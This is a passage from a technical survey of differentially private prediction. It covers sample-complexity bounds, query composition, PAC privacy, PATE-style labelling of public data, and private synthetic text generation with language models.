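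Their other algorithm needs about d²/(εα) + d/α² examples. It chooses a rule in a similar way but uses it to relabel the training data. The new labels fit a rule in the class perfectly, so the algorithm can then use the soft vote. The relabelling idea came from earlier work on private training by Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer. The extra factor of d comes from the privacy proof. Changing one record in T changes the list of rules, and the proof has to match each old rule with a new one that agrees with it on nearly all of the data, which requires a larger T.

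*Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, October 2025) removes the extra factor. Its algorithm puts a random fraction ε of the examples in T and the rest in W. As before, it lists one rule for each labelling of T, chooses a rule h with the exponential mechanism, and relabels T with h. The soft vote then answers the query from the relabelled T, with its privacy parameter set to 1. This weak setting is enough because any given record is in T with probability only about ε, which reduces the overall privacy loss to order ε. Because the soft vote's parameter stays at 1, the number of models does not grow as ε shrinks.

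The difficulty is how to score h. Scoring it on T alone is private, but T must then contain d/α² examples to identify a good rule despite the noise, and the whole dataset must be 1/ε times larger. Scoring h by its errors on all the data would use the data better, but it breaks the privacy proof. Two rules that agree on all of T except the changed record may disagree everywhere on W, so their scores could be far apart. Li, Wang and Ye instead give h the score

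min over f in the class of (disagreement between h and f on T + error of f on W),

where lower is better. For example, if some rule f disagrees with h on 1% of T and misclassifies 8% of W, the score of h is at most 9%, however badly h itself does on W. The score depends on h only through its labels on T, so one changed record has little effect. Meanwhile W supplies the d/α² examples needed to average out the noise, and T needs only about d/α. The total is about d/(εα) + d/α², which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

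Because h depends on the data, the relabelled examples are no longer independent draws, and the usual accuracy guarantee for the soft vote does not apply. In private training, the strong generalization guarantee of full differential privacy can solve this problem, but prediction privacy is too weak for that. Li, Wang and Ye therefore require each model in the vote to be a rule from the class that fits all of its relabelled examples. With enough examples, any two rules in the class that agree on the sample are also close on new data, so the models are accurate whichever h was chosen.

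The table compares the bounds for d = 10, α = 1% and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging (Dwork and Feldman) | d/(εα³) | 100,000,000 |
| Stable learner with flipped answers (Dagan and Feldman) | d/(εα²) | 1,000,000 |
| Relabelling (Dagan and Feldman) | d²/(εα) + d/α² | 200,000 |
| Relabelling with the new score (Li, Wang and Ye) | d/(εα) + d/α² | 110,000 |
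| Ordinary learning, no privacy | d/α² | 100,000 |

At these settings, then, one private prediction needs little more data than an ordinary one, but the newer methods can need far more computation. Averaging only repeats ordinary training r times, while the newer methods choose from a list of all the ways the class can label T. With d = 10 and 1,000 examples in T, the general bound on the length of that list is about 2 × 10²⁴. Dagan and Feldman left open whether a general method could save as much data with little more computation than ordinary training.

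## What happens when a service answers many queries?

Dwork and Feldman recommend single-query privacy for applications in which each user asks few queries and users do not share their answers. Suppose 1,000 patients each ask a diagnostic service about their own case, and every answer has ε = 1. Each patient sees only one answer. But if an insurer buys all 1,000 answers, or one person collects as many through 1,000 accounts, the single-query guarantee puts almost no limit on what they can learn.

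### How privacy losses add up

If a service answers k queries with fresh randomness each time, the probability of any sequence of answers is a product of k probabilities. Replacing one record changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(kε). The privacy losses therefore add up, even if each query depends on the earlier answers.

A service that answers 100 queries can keep the total ε at 1 by answering each query with ε = 0.01. At α = 0.1, this raises the number of models in the soft vote from 23 to 2,214, so the service needs nearly 100 times as much data as for one query.

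Simple addition is pessimistic, because it assumes that every answer gives away as much as possible in the same direction. In practice one answer may be slightly more likely with Ana's record and the next slightly less likely, and over many answers these effects partly cancel. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem. At the price of a small δ, it bounds the total loss by

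ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The first term covers the random fluctuations, which grow with the square root of k. The second covers the average loss, which is only about ε²/2 per answer when ε is small. With a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the vote needs 1,085 models for 100 queries and 10,847 for 10,000 queries, compared with 221,333 for 10,000 queries under simple addition. Even with advanced composition, answering 10,000 queries takes more than 400 times as much data as answering one.

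A service can lose less privacy if its queries resemble its training data. In *Model-Agnostic Private Learning*, Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta studied queries drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Models with error α then agree on most queries, and the privacy loss for m queries grows as √(mα) · log m instead of √m.

### Unlimited answers

Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Private Everlasting Prediction* that any algorithm that privately answers unlimited queries from a fixed training set needs essentially as much data as private training. If there are finitely many possible inputs, a user could query random inputs until every one has come up, then randomly pick one of the recorded answers for each. These choices form a complete model whose average error is no higher than the service's. The model is also private, by post-processing, because it is built only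 from the service's private answers. The training set must therefore have been large enough for private training.

Naor and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the service learn from the queries too. In each round, their algorithm trains models on separate parts of its labelled data and answers queries by a private vote among the models. It then relabels the queries with a single rule from the class and uses them as the next round's training set. With n examples and VC dimension d, a round can answer about (n/d)² queries, so the training set grows from round to round if n exceeds d². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a service with d = 10 that starts with 1,000 examples has 10,000 after one round and a million after two. The method works even for thresholds on the real line.

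Later answers can reveal earlier queries, so the service must protect queries too. The definition requires that changing one query barely affects the answers to all the others. The answer to that query is exempt because it has to depend on the query. Privacy holds whatever users ask, but the answers are accurate only if the queries come from the same distribution as the training data. The result is purely theoretical so far, because the formula in the proof requires more than 10²⁰ initial examples even when d = 1.

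### Paying only for hard queries

In February 2026, Chao Yan's *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* showed how to answer many queries without assuming that they resemble the training data. The service again trains models on separate parts of the data. For each query, it adds noise to the fraction of models that vote for 1 and compares the result with two noisy limits, near 3/8 and 5/8. The service returns the majority label if the result is outside the limits, which makes the query easy, and tosses a coin to choose the label if the result is between them, which makes the query hard.

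The service uses up privacy budget only when it gets a hard query. It draws the noise for the limits once and reuses it until the next hard query, so one small shift in that noise can offset the effect that replacing a record has on all the easy answers in between. To prevent too many hard queries, the algorithm retrains its models after each one, using only rules that agree with the coin toss.

Suppose someone fixes all T queries in advance. A class of VC dimension d can label them in at most about T^d ways. Each coin toss has at least an even chance of ruling out half or more of the remaining labellings. After about d log T hard queries, only one labelling is left, and the models agree on all later queries. A coin toss may give the wrong label, but at least one accurate model predicted that label, so adopting it reduces accuracy only slightly. But these small errors accumulate, so the models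 must be much more accurate at the start. This is the main reason the method needs about d^3.5 · log^3.5 T examples.

The argument does not cover users who choose queries based on earlier answers, because then there is no fixed list of labellings to shrink. Yan solves this case only for linear classifiers, where each hard query confines the candidate models to a hyperplane and at most d + 1 hard queries leave a single candidate. Dwork and Feldman's definition of a private prediction interface requires protection against users who adapt their queries, so the question is still open for other classes.

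The table gives the bounds that *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* compares, without constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Queries | Classes | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any sequence, using composition | All | d√T |
| All known before the first answer | All | d log T |
| From the same distribution as the training data | All | d^1.5 for any T |
| The same, with the queries also protected | All | d² for any T |
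| Fixed in advance but revealed one at a time | All | d^3.5 · log^3.5 T |
| Chosen in response to earlier answers | Linear classifiers in d dimensions | d^5.5 · log T |

At realistic sizes, the new bounds are larger than the one from composition, even though they grow more slowly with the number of queries T. For d = 10 and a million queries, the formulas give 10,000 examples for composition and about 31 million for queries fixed in advance. The bound for queries fixed in advance becomes the smaller one only at around 10¹⁶ queries.

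*Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Sanyal, 2026) proves a related result for services that learn the true label after each answer. For every class of finite Littlestone dimension, a private service that releases only its answers can keep its expected number of mistakes below a fixed limit, however long the stream runs, provided that the stream is fixed in advance and some rule in the class fits it.

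### The first experiments

Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) made the first experimental comparison of private prediction with private training in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*. They tested two private prediction methods and three private training methods on images of handwritten digits. One prediction method was Dwork and Feldman's vote, with 256 linear models, and the other added noise to the output of a single model. The training methods included loss perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that training minimises.

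With a total ε of 1 and δ = 0, the vote was the most accurate method for small query budgets, but loss perturbation became more accurate at about 80 queries. Adding noise to a single model's output did poorly throughout. At δ = 10⁻⁵, loss perturbation and DP-SGD, which adds noise to each step of training, were at least as accurate as the vote for every query budget.

A small calculation shows why the vote fades. In the formula that van der Maaten and Hannun give, a label with c votes gets weight e^(εc/B), where B is the query budget. At ε = 1 and B = 80, a unanimous vote of all 256 models has a weight of about 24.5, against 1 for each of the nine other digits. The service then outputs the unanimous label only 73% of the time. At B = 10 it does so practically always. (The formula also lacks the 2 in the exponent that the privacy proof needs. If the experiments used it as printed, loss perturbation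 should have overtaken the vote at about 40 queries.)

They also tested neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD was more accurate than a vote of 16 networks from about five queries onward. An ordinary network reached 86.6% accuracy, and even at ε = 5 the best private method fell short of it by at least 30%. Van der Maaten and Hannun suspected that the main weakness of private prediction was its crude privacy accounting, which assigns the same privacy loss to an answer whether the models all agree or are split.

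### A million queries under a different guarantee

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) reports 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of one million queries. This is far beyond anything in the 2020 experiments, but the guarantee is different. PAC privacy treats the training set as a random draw. In the paper's main example, the service includes each record from a pool in the training set with probability one half. The attacker may know the pool and the algorithm, but can learn about the draw only from the service's answers.

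The guarantee limits the mutual information between the training set and the answers, which measures how much the answers reduce uncertainty about the draw on average. If the total is at most I, an attacker who tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set succeeds with a probability p that satisfies

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ I.

The service allows 2⁻³² per query, or about 0.00023 for a million queries, which limits p to 51.08%, compared with 50% for guessing. A hundred million queries at the same rate would raise the limit to about 61%.

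Differential privacy sets the noise by the largest effect that one record could have on the answer for any dataset, while PAC privacy sets it by how much the answer varies across possible training sets. The service needs no noise if every training set leads to the same prediction. If a single-number prediction does vary, a limit of 2⁻³² requires noise with a standard deviation about 46,000 times that of the prediction. The high accuracy therefore suggests that for most CIFAR-10 images the prediction hardly depends on which records were drawn.

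Users can still choose queries that exploit earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues handle this by tracking what an attacker could already have inferred about the draw and recalculating the noise before every answer. They prove that the mutual information then grows only in proportion to the number of queries, even if an attacker chooses them.

Differential privacy protects Ana's record in every dataset, whereas the PAC bound averages over random draws of the training data. The PAC bound does not apply if the hospital trains on all its patients, or if the attacker has another source of information about which records the hospital used. Zhu and colleagues describe their result as matching differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but the two match only in how much they limit membership inference. Their experiment does not show that differentially private prediction can serve a million queries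 at that accuracy.

### Labelling public data

A service can also avoid answering an open-ended series of queries by using private predictions once, to train a model that it can release. The best-known version is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017. PATE trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data and uses a noisy vote among them to label a set of public inputs. A "student" model then learns from these inputs and labels. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the student is also private with respect to the original training data. Dwork and Feldman point out that the public inputs get no protection.

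The privacy loss then depends on the number of labels, not on the number of later users. With a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 1,000 labels would require about 3,400 models in the earlier example, by advanced composition. Bassily and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed for this kind of training depends on the VC dimension of the class. The approach needs much less data than private training in general because it can use public inputs, but it requires suitable ones. Public photographs are plentiful, for example, but a hospital may find no public records that resemble its own.

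Zhu and colleagues applied the same idea under PAC privacy. They privately labelled 210,000 public images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and removed labels that were likely wrong. A student model trained on the rest reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the success rate of membership inference limited to 50.49%. The student was more accurate than the service with its budget of a million queries, and it can answer any number of queries without further loss of privacy.

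Proofs of privacy give upper limits on leakage, and experiments can test how much occurs. In *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024), Chadha and colleagues attacked PATE and three other methods and found that leakage was much lower when the attacker could not choose the queries.

### Language models

For a language model, every token, or piece of a word, is a separate prediction, so even one page of text uses hundreds of queries. Amin, Bie and colleagues at Google (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, used private prediction to write artificial records that resemble private ones. Other people can then study the artificial records or train models on them. The method does not train a model on the private data. It puts the records into the prompts of an existing language model, and works as follows:

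1. Write many prompts, each asking for a text similar to one private record.
2. Run the language model on every prompt to get a score for each possible next token.
3. Limit the scores to a fixed range and average them across the prompts.
4. Choose a token at random, giving higher probability to tokens with higher average scores.
5. Add the token to every prompt and repeat.

Language models normally choose tokens at random in this way, and here the choice is also an instance of the exponential mechanism. If scores lie between −10 and 10 and are averaged over 1,000 prompts, replacing one record changes any average by at most 0.02. Choosing each token with probability proportional to e^(score/2) then gives a privacy loss of at most ε = 0.02 per token. Over 500 tokens, these losses add up to at most 10, but advanced composition gives a tighter bound of about 2.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

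The method further reduces privacy loss by also running the model on a prompt that contains no private data. When the two sets of scores are close, it uses the public set, and that token adds no privacy loss. This helps most with structured text, where field names and punctuation are easy to predict. Earlier methods could produce fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels, while this one produced thousands.

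Averaging works badly when the records in a batch have little in common, since the average of a hotel complaint and a novel review resembles neither. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025), Amin and colleagues grouped similar records before writing the prompts and replaced the average score with a private median. When most scores agree, one record can hardly move the median, so less noise is needed. They obtained better text with less privacy loss. However, the stated privacy loss depends on the data and the output rather than being fixed in advance. Both methods protect only the records in the prompts, not the data originally used to train the language model.

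None of these papers documents a public prediction service that gives its users this kind of guarantee, and Zhu and colleagues say private prediction has seen limited adoption. The 2014 work by Bilenko, Dwork and colleagues was part of a project on predicting clicks privately, but Dwork and Feldman say the project ended when the laboratory behind it closed.
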